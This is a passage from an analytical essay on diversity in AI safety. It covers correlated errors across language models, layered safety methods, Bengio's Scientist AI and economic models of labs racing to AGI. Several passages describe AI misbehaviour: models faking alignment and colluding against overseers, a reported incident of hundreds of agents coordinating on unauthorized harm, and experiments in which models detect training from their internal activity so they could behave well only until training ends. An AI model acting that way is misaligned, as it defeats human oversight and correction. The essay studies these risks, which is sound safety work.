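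That comparison probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. If two forecasters both give an event a 20% chance and it happens, both have an error of −0.8, even if 20% was a good estimate. The errors of two forecasters who knew the true probability of every event would have a correlation of 1. But the models did share some real faults. All three overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points. Their average squared error was also about twice that of the Metaculus community, so much of it seems to have been avoidable, unless the community had fresher news.

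### When every model is wrong

In a one-success case, the risk is that every strategy fails, and the earlier example of ten strategies showed that correlations between pairs don't determine how often that happens. Chen measured this directly by giving 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 companies, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7. All 67 models got the same 17 problems wrong, or 5.2% of the total. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicts only about 2%.

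Because the count is only seventeen, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The count would also include any problem whose official answer is wrong. Still, the excess is what we would expect if a few problems have some feature that makes every model fail, in addition to the models' general tendency to find the same problems hard.

For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer, but some models will choose correctly by guessing. When Chen asked 79 of these questions without the answer options, every model tested was wrong on 10 of them. Developing safe AI is much more like answering open-ended questions, so studies based on multiple-choice tests may underestimate how often every model fails.

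Chen's results also show how much variety can offer. The best single model solved 83.6% of the mathematics problems, and 94.8% were solved by at least one of the 67 models. Someone who consulted all of them and could always recognize a correct answer would therefore avoid about two thirds of the best model's errors. But recognizing a correct answer is hard. On another set of questions, Chen trained several programs to predict which model would be right, and they did hardly any better than always using the best model.

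Voting doesn't solve this problem either. Chen formed every possible trio from the 15 models. On the harder questions, a trio's majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than its best member, because two weaker models often outvoted a strong one. When the models were about equally accurate, a varied group beat repeated answers from the best model by 2.7 points. This fits the earlier finding that hedging makes most sense between strategies of nearly equal quality.

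### Choosing models that differ

Somebody who wants an independent second opinion needs a way to tell which models are different, and the name of the company is a poor guide. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose using file compression. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much two models' answers have in common as text. If C(x) is the size of answer x after compression and C(xy) is the size of both answers compressed together, then:

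distance = (C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

For example, suppose one answer compresses to 1,000 bytes and the other to 800. If they have nothing in common, they compress together to 1,800 bytes and the distance is 1. If they share many phrases and structures, they might compress together to only 1,200 bytes, and the distance is 0.4.

Two answers can also look similar just because they have the same length or use the same characters. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the bytes in every answer, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled text didn't predict. That part reflects the order in which a model arranges its text.

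They then gave the models ten standard tests with different questions. Pairs of models that were further apart on this measure chose the same wrong answer less often, even after allowing for accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning. The average correlation was a modest −0.22. Differences in meaning didn't predict fewer shared mistakes once the compression measure was held fixed.

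From about half a million possible groups of five models out of 38, Tieman and Markou took the 200 most diverse by their measure and compared them with other groups of similar accuracy. Under majority vote, the diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions and the others gave 12.7, so selecting for diversity removed about one wrong answer in ten. The diverse groups also gave slightly more correct answers, 72.4 per 100 compared with 71.6. If one success is enough, the relevant figure is how often all five models are wrong, which was only 0.39 fewer questions per 100 for the diverse groups.

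Tieman and Markou think the gains are small partly because even models from 20 companies differ little from one another. A group of funders could add only limited diversity by picking carefully among today's labs, and might add more by paying for a model unlike the existing ones.

### Why the models err alike

Leading AI models may make similar mistakes because they share training data, use similar training methods, have the same architecture, or learn from each other's answers. These factors usually occur together, so it is hard to separate their effects.

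Cohen and colleagues show how shared training data alone could lead models to make the same mistakes. If one case in a thousand is of some unusual type, a training set of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it, and every model trained on that set may then get such cases wrong. If three models each have their own training set of that size, the chance that all three sets lack the unusual type is only 5%. This result is theoretical and doesn't establish how much of the measured correlation comes from data. But it is worrying for AGI, because no lab has data on how a system behaves when it could overpower its developers.

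Spiro offers a hint that the models learned some of their mistakes from people. Before ChatGPT came out, human forecasters on Metaculus were overconfident about much the same subjects as the models are now, though the comparison covers only five.

The best-controlled evidence concerns preference training, in which developers adjust a model toward the answers people prefer. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same open model from before and after this step. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in an 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a 70-billion-parameter model. This shows that preference training makes a model agree more with itself, perhaps just because its answers vary less from one run to the next. Researchers would have to compare two different models with each other before and after the step to learn whether it also makes OpenAI's models agree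 more with Google's.

Kim and colleagues found that sharing an architecture made two models about 8 percentage points more likely to choose the same wrong answer. But models with the same architecture may also have been built from the same starting model or trained on similar data, so the architecture itself may not be the cause. Shared architecture also can't be the main reason models make the same mistakes, because models that shared neither architecture nor company still matched about 40% of the time on that leaderboard, three times the rate for random choices.

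Nobody has measured how much copying contributes to these similarities. Tieman and Markou mention distillation only as a possibility. The near-perfect match between the Google and Writer models suggests copying but could have other explanations.

Models may also make the same mistakes because some problems are hard. Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes without sharing a training set the way AI models do. Kohli tried to account for difficulty by grouping the sentence pairs by how much human readers disagreed about them. This explained only 7% of the gap between the vote's actual accuracy and the accuracy that independent errors would give, and finer groups explained 14%. Difficulty's true share could be larger, because the pairs that are hard for language models may differ from those that are hard for people. If difficulty is the main cause, a model with new data and a new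 architecture might still fail where the others do.

### From wrong answers to failed projects

In the earlier example of three projects with a 10% chance of a shared fault, the correlation between any two was 0.44, close to what Kohli and Begin and colleagues found between developers. The shared fault made it more than ten times as likely that all three would fail. If AGI projects were as correlated as today's models, three labs would therefore offer much less protection than they seem to in a one-success case, though the similarity would make the world somewhat safer in a one-failure case.

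There are good reasons to doubt that the number applies to catastrophic failures or to the current leading models. Rare, extreme failures could be much more or much less correlated than everyday mistakes such as missing a science question. Many of the tested models are also old. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and even Chen's models, which were new in June 2026, came before the current leaders.

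All of the tested systems are also language models. The results are therefore evidence about variety among labs that use roughly the same recipe, and very little evidence about what an approach such as LeCun's world models or LawZero's Scientist AI would add. Those systems might fail in quite different situations from language models, or they might share many of the same failures, as programs from the two universities did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

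The biggest gap in this evidence is that shared mistakes don't show whether models share goals. A wrong answer usually means that a model lacked some knowledge or reasoned badly. A catastrophe could instead come from a very capable system that understands what its developers want and pursues something else. Two models could make the same mistakes about geometry but have different goals, or make entirely different mistakes even though both have learned to seek approval above all else. Models with the same kind of goal could still be rivals, as they would be if each sought computing power for itself.

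Copies of one model can share more than factual errors. Tieman and Markou note that in July 2026, hundreds of agents built on one company's models coordinated on harmful activity that nobody had authorized, and few refused. Because the agents could influence each other, we can't tell from this incident how often separate copies would have done the same thing on their own. To measure that, researchers could put models from several labs into the same tempting situations, keep them from communicating, and count how often they misbehave in the same situations.

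## Spreading safety research over approaches that fail differently

If models from different labs go wrong together, the methods meant to keep them safe might also fail together. Developers rarely rely on one method. They train a model to behave well, test it before release, and have other programs monitor it afterward in case training and testing both missed something. Engineers call this defense in depth. For example, nuclear plant operators try to run the reactor reliably, but they also have surveillance systems and emergency plans for when that doesn't work.

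Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask how much layering safety methods helps if the layers share the same weaknesses. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together only once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated. If any one working method is enough, the ten independent methods are far safer than a single method that fails 1% of the time, while the ten correlated methods are ten times as likely to fail as that single method.

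Safety layers around one AI system are a one-success case, because any layer that works prevents the accident. So even people who think one failed AGI project would be too many have a reason to want varied safety methods. But variety can make a system less useful. Suppose ten monitors can each block an AI's actions, and each wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. Ten identical monitors together block 1% of harmless actions, while ten independent ones block 9.6%.

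Real methods fall somewhere between independent and identical. A failure mode is a condition under which a method has a real chance of failing, and two methods can share one without always failing together. Suppose ten methods share a failure mode that has a 10% chance of occurring, and each method fails 10% of the time overall. If the failure mode makes each method fail 90% of the time, all ten fail together 3.5% of the time. If it makes each fail 50% of the time, all ten fail together about 0.01% of the time.

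### Seven methods and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai score seven safety methods against seven failure modes. One is a high safety tax, where a method is so expensive or reduces performance so much that developers won't use it. Another is capability growth so extreme or sudden that the method stops working. Deception means models learn early in training to pretend to share their developers' goals, and collusion means AIs cooperate against the people who use them to check each other. Emergent misalignment is bad behavior that spreads from narrow training. Experiments found that training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly in many unrelated areas. A method may also fail if checking a piece of work isn't much easier than doing it, or if models don't generalize well from their safety training to new situations.

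| Method | How it works | Prone to | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favors the kind they rate highly | Capability growth, deception, emergent misalignment, hard checking, bad generalization | |
| AI feedback | Another AI does the rating, using written principles | Everything except the safety tax | |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which may outgrow the supervisor's mistakes | Everything except the safety tax | |
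| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, and training rewards the winner | Capability growth, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard checking, bad generalization | Safety tax |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find the internal activity that goes with concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it | Deception, bad generalization | |
| Scientist AI | Developers train a predictor that explains the world without pursuing goals | Safety tax | Capability growth, collusion |
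| Iterated amplification | A person splits a hard task among weaker AIs, and a new AI learns to do all of it | Safety tax, bad generalization | |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization have identical scores. Human feedback differs from them only on collusion, because when people do all the rating there is no second AI to collude with. By these scores, a developer who already uses human feedback and adds the other two gets no protection against any additional failure modes. These three methods also fit most easily into the labs' usual training process, which is why they are cheap and probably also why they fail in similar ways.

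Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. In theory, a good debater would expose a model that was only pretending to be aligned, and representation engineering covers the other failures except bad generalization. Dung and Mai therefore want frontier labs to study the combination, although in 2025 they knew of no state-of-the-art general system trained through debate. Combining the two methods would also mean combining their safety taxes. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the failures of methods with low safety taxes, but have the highest safety taxes themselves.

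The scores in the table don't always match the paper's text. In the table, iterated amplification is not prone to deception or collusion, but the text says that AIs working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. The table lists capability growth as uncertain for Scientist AI, while the text calls it a failure mode, since a superintelligent chatbot could manipulate people even if it started out with no goals. The discussion describes representation engineering as free of bad generalization, but the table and the detailed analysis both list this as one of its failure modes.

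These differences affect the ranking. Dung and Mai say that Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest failure modes. But in the table, iterated amplification ties with representation engineering at two each. In the text, iterated amplification has four, so representation engineering is safer by this count, and it is also cheaper. Counting is a crude way to compare methods, though, because representation engineering's two weaknesses, deception and bad generalization, are arguably the most likely to end in catastrophe.

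The scores are the authors' judgments, which they call highly exploratory, and don't account for other layers such as monitoring and safety testing. Their general advice is more secure than any single score. They think researchers should often prefer a method with unusual failure modes to a more reliable one that fails when the others do. Suppose the existing methods all fail together 10% of the time. Adding a method that fails 20% of the time overall, but 90% of the time when the others have failed, lowers the risk that every method fails to 9%. Adding an independent method that fails half the time instead lowers that risk to 5%.

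### An AI trained only to predict

Scientist AI is the best-funded attempt to develop an approach that fails differently from others. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed it for three jobs: helping scientists, checking the actions of other AI systems, and helping people build more capable AI safely. Its core is a program called the Predictor. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor might return a probability of 0.05 for the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030".

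LawZero would first sort the human text that the Predictor learns from, to keep the Predictor from picking up goals by imitating people. Direct measurements, proven mathematics and the results of running computer code count as facts. All other statements are recorded as things that people said. From a threatening message, the Predictor then learns that somebody wrote a threat, which gives it no reason to write one. When someone makes a claim, the Predictor treats the claim's truth as one possible explanation of why they made it, and estimates how likely the claim is to be true.

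LawZero uses a football example to explain why the training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. A footballer who is playing for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict the result could predict that Brazil will lose, then lose on purpose. A predictor rewarded for turning out to be right would have a similar incentive to influence events. The Predictor learns only from a fixed set of past data, so its training doesn't reward it for influencing the future.

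When someone asks a question, the surrounding software also has the Predictor estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the chance of some listed harm, compared with saying nothing. Suppose a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor might put the chance at 55%, then estimate a 30% chance that releasing that figure would lead to harm, and the software would withhold the answer. A company could use the same kind of check on actions its own AI agents propose.

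The formal safety case comes from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. It starts from all the Predictors that training might produce and groups them by how well they match the honest answer. The main result is:

chance of getting a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training begins, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the chance is at most one in 10,000. If C is a million, the formula gives no protection. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a disaster would take many wrong answers that fit together, which is unlikely to happen by accident, and that C is small because nothing in the training rewards the Predictor for its effects on the world. They don't measure either number in a working system,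 and they give only a list of requirements for sorting the training text.

The result also doesn't cover honest mistakes. If the data contain too little information about some hazard, even a perfectly honest Predictor will underestimate it, and so might any other system trained on the same human knowledge. Scientist AI may therefore underestimate the same hazards as the systems it is supposed to check.

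### What critics say about Scientist AI

Dung and Mai expect Scientist AI to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which would give developers a strong incentive to use the ordinary ones. Bengio disagrees, and told Wiblin in an April 2026 interview that Scientist AI could reuse almost all of the data and techniques behind today's models, need not cost more, and might even be more capable. When Wiblin asked why companies weren't investing in it if that was true, Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics and that the companies were too absorbed in short-term competition. The mathematics came out in July, so his first reason will explain the lack of interest less well as time passes.

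*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* makes the stronger claim that a system can't learn what causes what without acting in the world. If people who take a vitamin are healthier, for example, the vitamin may help them, or healthy people may be more likely to take it. A commenter replied that simple assumptions help a lot, such as the assumption that causes usually come before effects. The training data would also include medical trials and other experiments. So the Predictor could learn many causes from our experiments, but it might fall behind a system that ran its own.

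The same critic worries that Scientist AI's answers could themselves be unsafe. Asked how to cure cancer, it might recommend building an AI agent to do it. The check on harmful answers is meant to catch this, but it depends on the Predictor recognizing the danger. A Predictor much less capable than the agent it was checking might also misunderstand the agent's plans.

Raymond D suspects that a powerful hypothesis generator would have some awareness of its own situation, since it would probably form hypotheses about itself. Bengio and colleagues can accept that, because they want the Predictor to be able to forecast the effects of its own answers. Raymond D also suggests that mismatches between reality and the system's picture of it could work like lasting goals, even if nothing is hidden and every prediction is accurate. The formal argument mainly concerns systematic underestimates of harm,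 so it is less clear how it applies to these mismatches.

Bengio's plans have also moved toward market demand. He told Wiblin that developers could turn the Predictor into an agent by asking it how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He believes the same mathematics can show that this agent is safe, but the published result covers only the Predictor. If the agent works, it would lower the safety tax but also bring Scientist AI closer to the systems it was meant to differ from.

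The program has grown quickly. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* that LawZero was starting a campaign in February 2026 to expand to more than 200 staff. By April it had raised about $35 million from philanthropists. Nvidia donated computing resources in July (LawZero, 2026). In September Canada and Germany promised up to 300 million Canadian dollars, according to LawZero (2026). Riehl (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will pay for a Berlin office and for computing in Canada with the data center companies Hypertec and 5C.

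That is a lot of money for safety research, but Anthropic spends about that much on computing and infrastructure in two days, going by Epoch AI's estimate for the third quarter. A Scientist AI at the scale of the leading models would cost billions, so the most practical criticism is that it will arrive too late to matter. Bengio answers that nobody has a better path and that "the stakes are so high, we should try multiple approaches."

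### A mathematical theory of agents

Vanessa Kosoy's research group, CoRAL, works much further from today's systems. Kosoy wants a mathematical theory of learning agents that is good enough to prove that an AI of a certain design will do what its users want. Standard theories of learning work best when one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly true, but the world is too complicated for any AI to describe completely and accurately. Kosoy's answer, infra-Bayesianism, lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world and has the agent prepare for the worst case in the rest.

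This could help where Scientist AI is weak, because the Predictor's honest answer can be wrong if none of its hypotheses fits. ALTER (2026), a nonprofit associated with the work, reports that CoRAL has funding until about the end of 2027, partly from the UK's AI Security Institute and the UK research agency ARIA.

One objection is that nobody knows how to apply these theorems to a large neural network, and labs may build AGI before anyone finds out. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, defended this sort of work by arguing that experiments on current systems are most useful if future systems resemble them, and that researchers will otherwise need theories that don't depend on a particular design. Krakovna thought a line of research was worthwhile if it covered a reasonable assumption that others had neglected, and gave the controversial mathematical work of the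 Machine Intelligence Research Institute as an example.

CoRAL and LawZero rely on different assumptions about how to make AI safe, but they are probably less independent than they look. Both would fail if the conditions in their proofs didn't hold for the systems people build, or if the proofs came too late. A funder hedging against those failures would also need to support some work on today's models.

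### Why competing firms choose similar research

Bengio told Wiblin that the leading companies focus on small changes to the current recipe. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin offered a general explanation in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987), where they showed that firms competing for the same discovery tend to choose projects that are more similar than is best for society.

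Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 100, which they split if both succeed. The standard approach has a 60% chance of working, and if it works for one firm it works for the other. If both firms use it, each wins 30 on average. One firm could instead try an unusual approach that has an independent 30% chance of working.

| | Both use the standard approach | One tries the unusual approach |
|---|---|---|
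| Chance that at least one firm succeeds | 60% | 72% |
| Expected prize of the firm that might switch | 30 | 21 |
| Expected prize of the other firm | 30 | 51 |

Switching to the unusual approach raises the chance of a discovery by 12 percentage points at no extra cost, but it lowers the switching firm's expected share of the prize by 9 points. The other firm's expected share rises by more than 12 points because it shares the prize less often. In this example, society gains from trying an unusual approach that has any chance of working, but the firm won't try one unless the chance is at least 43%.

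A firm that is already losing has different incentives. If it expects only a tenth of the prize when both firms succeed, the standard approach is worth 6 to it and the unusual one 13.8. Wiblin suggested that a company far behind its rivals might bet on Scientist AI, and Bengio found this plausible, though neither named such a company.

Firms may have even less incentive to be different in safety research, because customers pay mainly for what a model can do. A government has less reason to care which firm gets the prize, so it can fund the unusual approach for the 12 points. Dung and Mai also suggest that publicly funded projects are better placed than private labs to pursue methods with a high safety tax. Canadian and German funding for LawZero is a small example of such public support.

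### When parallel research pays

In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961), the economist Richard Nelson analyzed when to develop several designs for the same purpose. The best time is early, when estimates of each design's cost and performance are poor and work is still cheap. Developers can take several designs far enough to get better estimates, then drop all but the most promising. Parallel work is less worthwhile if the early stages do little to improve the estimates, or if they cost almost as much as finishing the designs.

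The Manhattan Project is the most famous case. In May 1942 American officials had five possible ways to make the material for an atomic bomb. Three would separate the rare isotope uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, using centrifuges, electromagnets, or diffusion of a gas through a porous barrier. The other two would make plutonium in a reactor, with either graphite or heavy water to slow the neutrons. James Conant, a leader of the program, saw no clear favorite and feared that Germany was ahead. The officials decided to pursue all five.

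They dropped the centrifuge before the end of the year and kept heavy water as a small backup. In 1944 they added a plant for thermal diffusion, a method the Navy had been developing. The uranium plants ended up working in sequence. Thermal diffusion enriched the uranium slightly, gaseous diffusion enriched it further, and the electromagnetic plant finished the enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb. Graphite reactors made the plutonium for the first test and for the Nagasaki bomb.

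A minor project inside the program became just as important. The Los Alamos laboratory had planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. In 1944 its scientists learned that plutonium from reactors would start its chain reaction too early for this to work. They switched to implosion, which squeezes the plutonium from all sides. A small group had been studying it since 1943. Dung and Mai recommend keeping AI safety methods in reserve for the same reason. Their example is the POST agent, a proposed kind of agent that has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. Such an agent should have no reason to resist being shut down, so developers could turn to it if resistance became a serious problem.

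The Manhattan Project had some advantages that AI safety lacks. A separation plant that didn't work wasted money but didn't make anyone else less safe, and the project needed only one good source of material. Engineers could also measure how much uranium-235 a plant produced, whereas safety researchers often can't tell whether their method has worked.

### What a trial is worth

Suppose there are two approaches to building AGI, each as likely to be sound as flawed. A sound approach has an 80% chance of producing a safe system, and a flawed one has a 20% chance. If developers pick one now, they have a 50% chance of a safe system.

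They could instead run a small trial of each and then put everything into the better one. A sound approach always passes its trial, and a flawed one fails with probability d. If both pass or both fail, they toss a coin. Let ρ be the correlation between the two approaches' flaws. The two differ in quality with probability (1 − ρ)/2. When they differ, the trials raise the chance of choosing the sound one from ½ to (1 + d)/2, and choosing it adds 60 percentage points to the chance of safety. So:

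gain from the trials = 60 × (1 − ρ)/2 × d/2 = 15 × d × (1 − ρ) percentage points

Now suppose the two trials use up time and people, which lowers the chance of safety by 4 points in total. These are the final chances of a safe system, compared with 50% for picking one immediately:

| Chance that a trial exposes a flaw | Independent flaws | Correlation of 0.5 | Same flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 61% | 53.5% | 46% |
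| 50% | 53.5% | 49.8% | 46% |
| 0% | 46% | 46% | 46% |

In the bottom row, flaws appear only after the irreversible step, for example when a system has become powerful enough to resist correction. The developers then learn nothing from the trials and are worse off for having run them. When flaws are independent, each trial is worth running only if it exposes a flaw at least 27% of the time.

Trials also can't help developers choose between approaches that always share the same flaws, as in the right-hand column. Developers could still learn from trials that both approaches are flawed, which would be valuable if they were able to stop. The table doesn't count this benefit because it assumes that they always go ahead.

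Deception is especially damaging here because it can hide flaws during a trial. Bengio told Wiblin that current models are likely to detect when people are testing them. In LawZero's experiments on open models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, researchers blanked out some of the models' internal activity or added random noise to it, and the models could easily identify where. The models could also learn from examples to distinguish blanking from noise. Developers have used blanking during training and sometimes add noise when running a finished model, so a model might use the difference to detect whether it is in training. It could then behave well until training ended.

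### Scarce researchers and the systems people are building

Safety research has few experienced people, and an unfinished approach provides no protection. Suppose 200 researchers have five years, or 1,000 researcher-years in total, and each approach takes 300 researcher-years to become usable. They could finish three approaches with 100 researcher-years left over, but if they split their time equally among ten, each would get only 100 and none would be usable.

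Nelson would advise starting with many approaches and then narrowing them down. The researchers could spend the first year on all ten, with 20 people on each, and then put everyone on the best two. That would leave 800 researcher-years for work that needs 560. But this plan has the same weakness as the trials. If the first year doesn't show which approaches are better, the researchers will have spent 160 researcher-years on eight approaches that they abandon more or less at random. They would also have to be willing to switch, which is hard for people who have built a career on one method.

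There is also a strong case for backing safety methods that fit the systems companies are building. A safety method helps only if it works and the developers of the most capable AI use it. Suppose better feedback training would raise the chance that AGI is safe by 5 percentage points if labs used it, and labs are 95% likely to use it. Its expected benefit is then 4.75 points. If Scientist AI would raise the chance of safety by 40 points but labs are only 10% likely to adopt it, its expected benefit is smaller, at 4 points.

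This argument has become stronger since 2017. Krakovna noted that year that industry researchers tended to expect future systems to resemble current ones, while others were less sure. The leading labs have used transformers ever since, and their methods for making models safe have carried over from one generation to the next. If AGI arrives soon, it will probably come from methods close to today's.

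But the numbers in the example could easily change. If the chance that labs adopt Scientist AI rose from 10% to 20%, it would be worth 8 points and become the better investment. Funding an effort to make developers more willing to accept a safety tax could therefore do more than funding either method, and Dung and Mai consider political action central to that effort. Feedback training may also have reached diminishing returns, since thousands of people at the labs already have commercial reasons to improve it.

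Funders might also all reject an unusual approach for the same mistaken reason. Krakovna mentions the idea of a lottery among research proposals that pass a quality test. Some proposals that reviewers underrate would then get funded, but some that they are right to prefer would lose out. This loss is small if reviewers can recognize bad proposals but can't reliably rank the good ones.

Labs could attach Scientist AI to their existing agents as a guardrail, which would make the choice between unusual methods and practical ones less stark. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* is skeptical of the full plan but supports this part, which it interprets as fine-tuning an existing language model to predict what might go wrong with a request. That would cost much less than training a new system from scratch. But a guardrail made from an ordinary language model might miss the same things as the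 agent it checks, since even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Before counting such a guardrail as a separate layer, a lab could collect cases where its agents caused harm that its existing monitors missed, and see how many the new guardrail catches.

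## How the number of competing labs changes speed and risk

Starting a second AI project may well make the first one hurry, leaving it less time to check its work. Most of the calculations so far left this out, giving each project fixed odds, such as a 20% chance of failing, however many rivals it had. Economists have built models in which labs choose their speed based partly on what their rivals do, and in those models an extra lab usually makes the existing ones more dangerous.

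The best-known early model is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that each team in the model has some capability and can give up speed for safety. The fastest team wins, and its level of safety is the chance that no disaster follows. A disaster leaves every team with nothing. The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team minds a rival winning safely.

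Suppose the leading team is 0.3 ahead of the runner-up, and a rival's safe win is worth half as much to a team as its own. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up can win with a level just under 0.3. Winning that way is worth slightly less to the runner-up than losing, which is worth 0.6 × ½ = 0.3, so it doesn't try. If the leader chose any higher level, the runner-up would overtake it. The leader therefore stops at 0.6, which leaves a 40% risk of disaster. If a rival's win is worth nothing to the runner-up, the leader can go no higher than 0.3, and the risk is 70%.

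Adding teams shrinks the leader's average lead over the second-best team. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere in some range, that lead averages a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. Going from two teams to five therefore halves the lead that the leader can give up for safety.

### Racing for a prize that isn't worth winning

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Spending more on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, but it leaves less for safety and so makes doom more likely. The firm takes much of its extra chance from its rivals, while everyone shares the extra danger. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in doom.

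They also find a critical market size, above which firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Suppose, for example, that AGI is worth 10 to the winner and a catastrophe costs every firm 30. If the risk of catastrophe is 40%, the winner expects 10 × 0.6 − 30 × 0.4 = −6. A firm that stays out while a rival goes ahead expects −12, because a catastrophe would still hit it. If it races the rival on equal terms, it has an even chance of −6 or −12, which averages −9. So it races, and would do so even if the extra competition raised the risk to 45%, which would leave both firms expecting −10.75.

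In this example, winning is worthwhile only if the risk is below 25%. The critical market size is the number of firms at which competition pushes the risk past that point. UChicago Harris (2026) suggests that this helps explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while racing to build it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result for two countries. If a country would suffer the same loss from a catastrophe whoever caused it, a higher risk doesn't deter it from racing.

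Above the critical size, every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI, but firms might still break a promise to stop. If the others stopped, the last firm could take its time, which would lower the risk and might make AGI worth building after all. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more hopeful about cooperation. It disputes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

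Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner on average, but it lowers the risk of doom when the number of firms is below the critical size and raises it when the number is above. A government that limits computing power in a market with two or three labs could therefore increase the risk.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding a public project that puts safety ahead of speed can help. It might win the race, and it might encourage private firms to be more careful. Suppose two private labs would each pose a 30% risk if they won, and a public project with a 10% risk joins them. If all three are equally likely to win and only the winner matters, the overall risk falls as long as the private labs' risk stays below 40%. If the public project has only a 10% chance of winning, that limit drops to about 32%. A very slow project would win too rarely to help much, and a fast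 one might push its rivals to hurry. If any lab's failure is enough to harm everyone, the public project helps only by making the others more careful.

### Three labs, one hazard and one prize

Gan (2026) models the race between AI labs quantitatively in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable, devotes 5% to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge accumulates month by month, so a slower lab knows more about controlling its AI by the time it becomes dangerous.

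Gan measures danger as a hazard that adds up over the takeoff period. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard, so a total of 1.39 means a 75% chance. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab owns. Otherwise, each lab has a business of fixed value, and one lab also wins a prize for commercial leadership worth three times that value.

Suppose three labs are moving at the same pace, and one of them considers arriving a month later. The delay has two costs:

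- The lab has to wait longer for its money. The monthly discount rate, r, is 0.25%, so this costs 0.25% of what the lab expects to own.
- The lab is less likely to win the prize. The sensitivity of the contest, κ, is 0.075, which means that a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. Arriving a month late lowers the lab's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. Since the prize is worth 1.5 times everything the lab expects to own, this costs it another 2.5%.

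The benefit is a lower hazard. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the reduction in total hazard if every lab arrives a month later. With N labs, each accounts for 1/N of the hazard, so a lab that delays alone gets only V/N. It stops slowing down when the benefit equals the two costs:

V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Here π is the prize's share of the total value of all the labs, which is one half when there are three labs. Multiplying by N gives Gan's condition for a race:

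V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three labs, the right side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. At a risk of 75%, a month of delay worth 8.3% would lower the probability of catastrophe to about 73%, and a racing lab rejects any month of delay worth less than that. If a common rule sets the same pace for every lab, no lab gains or loses a lead, and the labs together count the whole hazard. The condition is then V = r, so they keep slowing down until another month of delay is worth only 0.25%.

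| | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

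The 6% comes from a near-total halt to capability research, with a takeoff lasting almost six years. Gan leaves out foreign rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks US labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If American labs can't safely give up more than a year, the 47% in the last row is a better guide to what a US-only rule could achieve.

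In the model, labs also slow to the common-rule pace if they all publish their capability findings immediately. Speed no longer helps a lab win the prize, because every discovery reaches all the labs at once. Each lab's research also moves all the labs forward together, so each one weighs the whole hazard against its own gain. Real publication would fall short of this, because a lab that published late would keep a head start, and labs could withhold some research.

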